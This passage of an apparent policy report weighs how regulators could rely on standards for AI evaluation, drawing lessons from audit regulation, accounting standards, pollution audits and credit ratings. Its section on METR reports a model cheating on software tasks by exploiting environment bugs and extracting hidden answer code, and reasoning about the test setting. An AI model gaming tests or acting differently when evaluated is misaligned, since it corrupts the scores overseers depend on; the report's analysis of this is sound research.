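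Representative Ann Wagner's SEC Reform and Restructuring Act is a second attempt. Her June 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9329* (2026), would end the PCAOB two years after enactment and create an office within the SEC to replace it. The PCAOB's rules would remain in effect as SEC rules. The new office would have to run a "continuing program of inspections", but the clause creating that duty does not repeat the current timetable. A House committee approved the bill 28 to 23, and it reached the House calendar on 3 September, according to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026), which listed no floor vote at that point.

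Under the bill, auditors would still have to register with a public authority that could punish them, so they would not return to self-regulation. But their regulator would no longer have its own board and budget. According to the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner's *Section-by-Section*, the SEC would set the new office's budget directly, while companies would keep paying the fees.

One argument for the change is that the PCAOB, unlike the SEC, must keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or final decision. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reported that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said accounting firms "slow roll" cases for this reason. Six former PCAOB members opposed the 2025 attempt and warned of significant harm to American financial markets, according to Ho's *Former Board Members Speak out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*.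 They were obviously attached to the institution, but they also knew what its inspections had found.

The SEC can change the PCAOB without a new law. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. Eight days later the SEC (2026) appointed a new chair, Jim Logothetis, and three other members of the five-person board. Logothetis worked at EY, one of the largest audit firms, for forty years before retiring in 2019. In March the SEC also began hiring for its own group on auditor misconduct, and the National Law Review's article suggested that the main enforcement role might be moving to the SEC.

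The PCAOB has also been relaxing some of its own requirements. In June it proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest auditors to employ an outside expert to assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. This might reveal the causes of bad audits sooner, but a firm whose system looks impressive on paper can still do poor work.

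The PCAOB is still taking enforcement action. In November it moved to strip 97 audit firms of their registration, which *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) called the largest such action in the board's history. It also won a federal court case on 30 September that arose from disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026).

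The PCAOB may also move closer to a private standard-setter again. In its 2026 strategy consultation, it asked whether to align its standards with the international ones, as Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reported. It could adopt privately written standards and still keep its power to inspect the auditors who use them.

### International accounting standards in Europe and America

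The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board based in London, writes the accounting standards that much of the world uses. In 2002 the European Union required its listed companies to use them in their consolidated accounts from 2005. Each standard becomes binding only after the European Commission endorses it, whereas the SEC accepted FASB's future standards in advance.

Under the EU's regulation, an accounting standard must be consistent with a "true and fair view" of a company's finances and conducive to the European public good. It must also produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. A private advisory group gives the Commission technical advice, and representatives of the member states vote on the proposal.

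The hardest case was IAS 39, a standard on financial instruments such as loans and derivatives. In November 2004 the Commission endorsed it but left out two sets of provisions:

- One gave companies a wide choice to report financial assets and debts at current market values. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors feared that banks would misuse it.
- The other limited hedge accounting, which lets a bank offset gains on one instrument against losses on another. Some banks, especially in France, complained that the limits would make their profits look more volatile than they were.

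The IASB narrowed the option to use market values in 2005, and the EU then accepted it. They did not settle their dispute over hedging, so the EU kept its exception. Endorsing each standard separately gave the EU influence over a board it did not control. It also gave well-organised companies a second chance to lobby against rules they had failed to stop at the IASB. The Commission could omit provisions but could not write replacements, which limited how far the European version could differ from the IASB's.

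Foreign companies listed in the United States could already file accounts under other standards, but they had to show how the figures would differ under American ones. In November 2007 the SEC dropped this requirement for foreign companies that used the international standards exactly as the IASB had issued them. European banks that relied on the EU's hedging exception qualified only during a two-year transition, so the EU's change to the text made it less useful abroad.

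The SEC based its decision partly on its staff's review of the accounts of more than 100 foreign companies that applied the standards. It also considered how far the IASB and FASB had reduced the differences between their standards, and whether the IASB had sound governance and enough money to continue.

In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision if the IASB did not have stable funding. American companies must still use FASB's standards. The SEC considered letting them use the international standards and published a possible timetable in 2008, but never made the change. By accepting the international standards only from foreign companies, the SEC could help those companies without giving up control over accounting at home.

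### Which kind of control each regulator chose

| Case | Control over content | Control over the drafting body | Control over people who apply the rules | What the authorities tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB and the SEC | The SEC accepts standards in advance but can overrule them | Statutory criteria, views on appointments, budget review | The SEC reviews company filings; registered auditors check accounts | Whether the body was independent, properly funded and responsive |
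| Audit standards and the PCAOB | The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules | The SEC appoints the board and approves its budget | Registration, inspection and discipline of firms | Whether the profession could police itself |
| International accounting standards in the EU | The Commission endorses each standard and can omit parts | Little when it rejected parts of IAS 39 | National authorities enforce the rules on companies | Whether each text suited European law and the public good |
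| International accounting standards and the SEC | Foreign companies must use the full text | No power to appoint members, but attention to governance and funding | SEC staff review foreign companies' filings | Whether companies applied the standards well and the board could last |

A regulator with influence over the body that drafts standards has less need to review each one. The SEC could accept FASB's standards in advance because it had a say in how FASB worked, whereas the EU had little influence over the IASB and checked each standard. Most countries that recognised an international standard for AI evaluation would probably be in the EU's position. They would have to either review each edition, which takes expertise, or gain a role in overseeing the body that writes it.

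Auditing also needed someone with enough independence and authority to check the audits themselves. Even perfect SEC supervision of the AICPA's committee would not have provided that. AI evaluation resembles auditing in this respect, since the public usually sees a report and little of the work behind it.

### What depends on a regulator's legal powers

An AI standard-setter could adopt several of the conditions from section 108 now by requiring most of its trustees to be independent of developers and evaluators, deciding by majority vote and committing to review its standards promptly. A public authority could publish these as its conditions for recognizing the standard-setter and explain when it would withdraw recognition. But losing recognition would do the standard-setter little harm unless recognition had been valuable to it.

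The rest is harder to borrow:

- Only a legislature can create a compulsory fee like the one that funds FASB. Without such a fee, a standard-setter for AI would need donors or money from the companies it affects.
- The SEC can overrule FASB because it has the authority to write accounting rules itself. Illinois's emergency management agency has no comparable stated authority over AI auditing standards.
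- SEC staff could study how foreign companies applied the international standards because those companies had to file their accounts. Illinois will receive audit reports, but with redactions by the developer.
- Registration, inspection and discipline require a licensing law and an authority that can demand an evaluator's records.

The European Commission has the powers closest to those the SEC had. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that break the rules. It could therefore refuse to rely on a weak evaluation and ask for better evidence. But the AI Act gives it no general power to license or discipline the evaluators that developers hire.

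## Do recognised standards improve audits where enforcement is weak?

The closest evidence, from pollution audits, company accounts and credit ratings, mostly suggests that recognising a standard for AI evaluations will not improve evaluators' work much if nobody inspects it. Reports in these fields became more accurate or more credible when someone started checking the auditors' work, while new standards alone made little measurable difference. Audits probably also improve when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor, although the best experiment on this changed several things at once. None of these studies concerned AI, and most took place where a regulator could already impose penalties.

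### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. On paper the rules were stricter than any in AI evaluation. Audit teams needed specified degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

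The regulator, the auditors and the factories all said that the system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. The regulator expected the reports to be wrong and barely reviewed them.

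Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for four changes, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A factory could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one, so a reputation for leniency stopped bringing in work.
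2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of taking real measurements, and it didn't depend on what the auditor found.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, so inventing a number became risky.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

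The changes were meant to support each other. If auditors had received only a higher fee, they could have kept it or passed some back to the factory. Repeat checks alone would have left auditors wanting to please the factory that might rehire them. Random assignment wouldn't have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for the work.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of their particle readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where 19% of the repeat readings fell. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

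The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest firms, though the estimate is less certain when Duflo and colleagues compare these firms' readings directly with the repeat checks. The firms measured the same pollutants by the same procedures under both systems, so the difference did not come from a better technical standard.

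Factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator used severe penalties mainly for the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

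The Gujarat experiment has an important limit as evidence about AI. The regulator there punished polluters but lacked honest information about them. Where no authority can penalise a developer for a dangerous model, more honest evaluations might not change what the developer does.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. But a regulator that copied only the central pool, for example, could not count on the same result. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

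The repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI, because a second evaluator would need the same version of the model and the same access to it. Random assignment would also need adjustment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. AI evaluators also specialise, so it would make little sense to assign a biology group to test a model's hacking skills.

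### Better standards or better enforcement?

*Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) studied 26 countries and found that shares became easier to trade around the time of the switch to international accounting standards, in about 2005. That would be expected if investors trusted the new accounts more. But several countries had also tightened their enforcement of accounting rules at about the same time, and Daske and colleagues warned against crediting the standards alone.

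Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effects of adopting IFRS from those of changes in enforcement. They asked securities regulators, accountants and academics when enforcement had changed in 56 countries between 2001 and 2009, and compared the dates with quarterly data on liquidity, or how easily and cheaply investors could trade shares. Liquidity gains around the switch to IFRS appeared in only five countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom), where it rose by 18% to 23%. All five had made substantial changes to enforcement, such as creating a new supervisory agency or starting to review companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. Countries that adopted the standards without such changes saw little benefit, even if they had strong legal systems.

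Two further comparisons support this result. Some companies had already been using the international standards voluntarily, so the compulsory switch changed little in their accounts. Their shares still became easier to trade in the countries that had tightened enforcement, but not in the others. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards, and shares there also became easier to trade.

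In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) instead take the same evidence to suggest that both the standards and the enforcement helped, and that the largest gains came from combining them. Christensen and colleagues accept that other reforms made at the same time, such as new rules for auditors, could explain part of the gains. They also accept that good standards might be necessary for enforcement to work, which is plausible because inspectors need clear requirements to inspect against.

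The study still gives reason to doubt that adoption alone delivers the benefits, but it doesn't show that a standard is worthless without enforcement. The countries that made no changes already had securities regulators and courts, and their companies were replacing one set of accounting rules with another. AI evaluation has hardly any settled rules, so a first standard might help in ways that a replacement did not, for example by making reports easier to compare.

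### What inspection adds

Some governments don't let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate earnings less. The two groups showed no visible difference before inspections began. However, auditors were not randomly assigned to the groups, and countries that keep foreign inspectors out may differ in other ways too.

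Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors never look at. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used PCAOB-registered auditors. Their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditor, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. If AI evaluators responded similarly, one country's inspections could improve the reports other countries receive.

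*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) examines a similar group of companies. Their accounts improved soon after the PCAOB inspected their auditors, but they did not borrow or invest more until the PCAOB published its inspection reports, which took an average of 863 days. Their long-term debt then rose by 11.5% and their investment by 10.9%. Both increases started from a low base, with debt going from about 8% of assets to 8.9%. Lenders apparently needed to know that someone had checked the auditor. A confidential review of an AI evaluator might therefore improve its methods without giving other regulators any reason to trust it.

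American investors also seem to have found company earnings more believable after PCAOB inspections replaced the profession's own peer reviews. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) reports that share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a given earnings surprise. The inspections began at different times for different auditors, which helped separate their effect from that of the other reforms that followed Enron. However, the study does not measure whether the audits were better. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the PCAOB did not fund the study.

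In all of these cases the companies still chose and paid their auditors, so inspection can help even if the way auditors are paid stays the same. But these inspectors could demand an audit firm's files and punish the firm, and the studies don't show whether a voluntary review would work as well.

Inspection does not make audits reliable either. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects its members' inspection results for the six largest audit networks. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits of listed companies and similar bodies with at least one serious deficiency fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022. The share then rose every year, reaching 35% in 2025, or 292 of 836 audits according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*.

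A deficiency in this survey usually means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, and the company's accounts may still be correct. The figures also depend on which audits regulators choose to inspect and how strictly they inspect them, so the recent rise doesn't prove that auditing has got worse. Even so, inspectors are finding these deficiencies at large firms with detailed standards, decades of practice and licences they can lose. IFIAR has asked the networks to reduce the figure by 2027, but its target would still leave deficiencies in 24% of inspected audits.

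AI evaluators might do better or worse than this, but nobody inspects enough of their work to know. A regulator that relied on a private standard without inspections would have no comparable number and could easily mistake a lack of reported failures for good performance.

Inspectors often withhold the most useful details. Of the 52 regulators in IFIAR's survey, 41 publish something about their inspections of individual audits, but only eight name the audit firm. Shroff's results suggest that withholding such details reduces the benefit of inspections. Regulators do follow up in private, and 46 of the 52 require firms to report how they have dealt with the findings.

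### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American regulators had used their ratings since the 1930s, and in 1975 the SEC built them into its rules for brokers. A broker could hold less capital against a bond if a "nationally recognized" agency had rated it highly. SEC staff decided which agencies qualified, mainly by whether investors already relied on their ratings. California's AB 1405 comes close to the same test of popularity by requiring AI auditors to follow "widely recognized" standards.

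In 2006 Congress created a registration system for credit rating agencies but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. The ratings had strong official recognition, but no public authority was responsible for checking their quality.

Bond issuers usually paid for their own credit ratings. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion article by Scholl, describes how banks before the 2008 crisis packaged loans and paid an agency to certify the package as AAA, the safest grade. If someone at the agency thought the package did not deserve that rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Official recognition probably made this problem worse, because a high rating reduced a broker's capital requirement whether or not the broker believed the rating.

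Some evidence suggests that payment affected the rating agencies' judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which compared two teams within one agency that assessed the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia, also in 2011, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study shows that payment caused all the bad ratings, since many people who had nothing to gain from high ratings also misjudged the housing market.

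The reforms that followed dealt with only part of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they would earn something even if the issuer went elsewhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and required the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year. Congress also considered having a public body assign a rating agency to each issuer but settled for a study, and issuers mostly still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

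Scholl thinks that IVOs would face the same pressures. Developers would prefer the fastest and cheapest IVO that met the government's minimum, and the penalties for missing a danger might arrive years later, if at all. This delay seems especially relevant to AI because an evaluator who overlooked a rare and dangerous capability might look competent for a long time, whereas a repeat check in Gujarat could expose a false reading within days. California's agency will be able to suspend an IVO, which is more than the SEC could do about a poor rating method, but it will have to look at IVOs' work to know when to do so.

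Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around for an evaluator. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs develop better methods. This is a real drawback, because an evaluator that receives work regardless of quality has less reason to improve. Gujarat addressed this by paying auditors more for accuracy. That worked because their reports could be checked against a trustworthy second measurement, and AI evaluation would need something similar.

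### Can buyers, insurers or reputation do the job?

There is some evidence that reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate even where enforcement is weak. In Gujarat's corrupted market, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, because each has more to lose. Consistent with this, Shroff found that publishing an inspection report made less difference to clients of the four largest audit firms, presumably because lenders already trusted those firms. AI evaluation has few established organisations, so a careless report could do one of them lasting damage. But Duflo and colleagues also cite recent American history as evidence that even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without oversight.

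Outsiders with no official status have also changed companies' conduct. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers, journalists and campaigners exposed biased algorithms, which led to voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits and product redesigns. The Gender Shades audit, for example, revealed differences between demographic groups that NIST had not been measuring in its regular tests of facial recognition. The companies had neither chosen nor paid these auditors and could not easily stop them from publishing. The same approach would work less well for dangerous capabilities in frontier models, because evaluators often need versions of the model that only the developer can provide.

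Insurers have a more direct reason to care about accuracy, because they lose money when a test misses a danger. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, long before OSHA existed to recognise its work. Private testing can therefore become established without a regulator, though this example doesn't show how much safer the products became. The arrangement also depended on fires being common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them. An insurer would have much less evidence for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

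Buyers might demand good evaluations too, but Scholl points out that some would assume the developer of a lightly tested model had focused on useful features. The buyer of an unsafe building may lose the building, whereas most of the harm from a misused AI model could fall on people who never bought it.

Voluntary assurance of companies' social and environmental reports is a warning about what can happen when demand for certificates exceeds demand for scrutiny. Raji and colleagues cite criticism that many companies did the minimum needed to say that someone had checked their reports, and that many assurance providers used standards too general to give readers much comfort. (The IAASB's newer standard, ISSA 5000, is partly an attempt to fix this.)

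A company can also cite a respected method to promote its product. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a methodology it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected its photos of faces. Anyone who publishes a standard for AI evaluation should expect developers to advertise their compliance in the same way, and must be willing to contradict them publicly.

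## Is AI evaluation settled enough for a standard that regulators can rely on?

AI evaluation is settled enough for a standard on what evaluators must record and disclose, but mostly not for one on how to run the tests. A regulator that wrote a pass mark into law today would be relying on scores that can change several-fold with the scoring rule. In two well-documented evaluations from 2026, the same model got very different results depending on choices that no recognised standard covers, so an inspector could not have said which result was correct.

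### What an auditor needs before giving an opinion

Financial auditors do not have to decide what counts as profit, because accounting standards define it. Accountants also give opinions on other subjects, such as carbon emissions or compliance with a law. For this they use the IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Before accepting the work, the auditor must determine whether there are "suitable criteria", meaning benchmarks for judging the subject that have five characteristics:

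- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the report's intended readers make decisions.
- Completeness: they don't leave out factors likely to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand that information.

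If the criteria are unsuitable and nobody can fix them, the auditor must turn the work down unless a law requires it. If a law does require it, the report may not claim to follow ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting the work must consider withdrawing, and otherwise must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. Offering a lower level of assurance doesn't help, because criteria unsuitable for a thorough examination are also unsuitable for a limited one.

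The IAASB illustrates why with the example of customer satisfaction. One person might measure it by the number of complaints a company resolved, and another by the number of customers who bought again within three months. Both could work carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria either, so an auditor probably could not give an opinion on whether a developer kept its promise to "test thoroughly for serious risks".

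Official recognition of criteria makes the auditor's job easier. Unless something suggests otherwise, an auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or if a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process and they meet readers' needs. But if the criteria are bad, recognition gives auditors a reason not to examine them closely.

Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the field should stop reinventing rules on independence and reporting, which ISAE 3000 and related standards already cover, and work on the missing criteria. His main evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. The big accounting firms could handle most of the requirements,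 which concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But there were few criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each firm built its own from the wording of the law and its internal views on what was sufficient.

BABL AI lobbied for this approach, so Brown's conclusion that the framework held up calls for some caution. The gap he describes is easier to believe because it also appears in frontier AI. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, if the promise was specific, but there are no comparable criteria for judging whether a model could carry out months of research on its own. Brown considers the American attestation standards equivalent in substance to ISAE 3000, so accounting firms that used California's special treatment for accountants would have the same problem.

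Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can limit an opinion to the part of a subject that has suitable criteria. The auditor should then consider whether that part meets readers' needs and whether the company has left out a more important part on which its results were worse. A regulator could learn little about a frontier model from an opinion on the developer's paperwork, even if that opinion were entirely accurate.

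### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

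The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

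An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. Under either of the last two rules, the time horizon is longer than these tasks. In METR's test, discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

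None of the three rules is right for every purpose. METR's usual rule suits someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly, so the rule can understate what the model can do. Finding a hidden answer also takes skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. The best solution may be to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time that evaluators often don't have.

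A standard would have to define cheating and specify how hard evaluators must look for it and which scoring rule produces the headline figure. It should also require evaluators to disclose the rate of cheating and the results under the other two rules, as METR did. Otherwise a regulator might see only the 11.3-hour figure. Evaluators would also need to publish their prompts and task instructions where this is safe, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

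METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well have been good judgement, but another evaluator could not have reproduced it by following a written rule.

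Neutrality was also a problem because OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an evaluator could follow a method perfectly and still get results that don't hold in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

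### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, connects the model to the games through a harness, software that passes information between them and determines what the model can remember. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. The other, the "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

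ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra performed far better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

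About five weeks earlier, in late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised the benchmark's standard harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and its coding product use these same settings.

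ARC Prize chose its approach to compare models under identical conditions and to measure the model's own intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder reported a test in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. That result is a good reason to distrust harnesses designed for particular games, but a weaker objection to OpenAI's settings, which are general features of its products.

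OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities should probably want it too, because people who misuse a model will have the features that produced it. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies. A standard could require one common harness for comparisons and a second test with the developer's best available features to find out what a model can do. Each score would have to be reported with the harness, the reasoning effort and the number of runs. ARC Prize's two headline figures differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, since 62.7% came from maximum effort and 99.9% from high effort.

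Labels showing which harness produced a score are easily lost. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that press coverage, including its own, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

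Another problem is that ARC Prize's testing policy uses a single run for each score. On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and one run per setting is not enough to tell whether this was a real effect or chance. But repeat runs would be expensive. The twelve runs behind the table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, or roughly $358,500 in total, so five runs at each setting would have cost nearly $1.8 million. Every one of the twelve also exceeded the policy's cap of $10,000 per run. There may be a simple explanation, such as donated computing credits, but an evaluator working under a recognised standard should have to record exceptions like this.

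### When the test itself is wrong

Sometimes every evaluator would get the same wrong result. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, models try to fix real software problems, and test cases check their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark) had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised their scores. Because the flawed tests lowered scores, a reader could not tell whether the final score was too high or too low.

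Consistent results would satisfy the reliability requirement in ISAE 3000, but they don't show that a method is valid, meaning that it can support the claim based on it. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Meta's testing of Llama 3. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but not how it behaved once its safeguards were removed, which further training can do cheaply. Meta's test could have measured refusals accurately and still been poor evidence of the model's risks.

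### Reporting, methods and pass marks

A standard for process and reporting covers what evaluators must plan, check, record and disclose. A standard for method covers how to run and score a particular test. A pass mark is the result at which a model counts as safe enough, or as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

Process and reporting standards are feasible now. The government institutes in the international evaluation network already agree on much of what they should contain, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and check their results, for example by reading transcripts. After METR's and ARC Prize's experiences, a useful standard would also require every report to disclose:

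- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how much time and access the evaluator had
- the harness, prompts, reasoning effort, number of runs and spending
- the scoring rules, and the results under any plausible alternative that would change the conclusion
- the range within which the test gives reliable results
- anyone who could change or block the report before publication

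The network's members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models. The last question includes the dispute over harnesses. A first standard could leave such questions open and require evaluators to explain what they did.

The "agreed-upon procedures" engagement used in auditing fits this stage of AI evaluation. The auditor carries out steps that the parties have agreed and reports the factual findings without giving an opinion. An AI evaluator could likewise report that a model achieved a certain score under stated conditions, and leave the regulator to decide what follows from it. Such a report would be less convenient for regulators than an assurance that the model is safe, but evaluators could support it with evidence.

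Method standards are feasible only for narrow tests backed by good evidence. A rule for scoring cheating on one set of software tasks could be ready fairly soon. A general method for measuring whether a model could escape human control is further off, because nobody has shown which test results would predict an escape.

Pass marks are the least ready to be standardized. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid them if cheating counted as failure, but not under either of the other scoring rules, so a developer free to choose the rule could decide whether its model needed the safeguards. A standard that specified the rule would remove that choice, but it wouldn't make the time horizon estimate more accurate.

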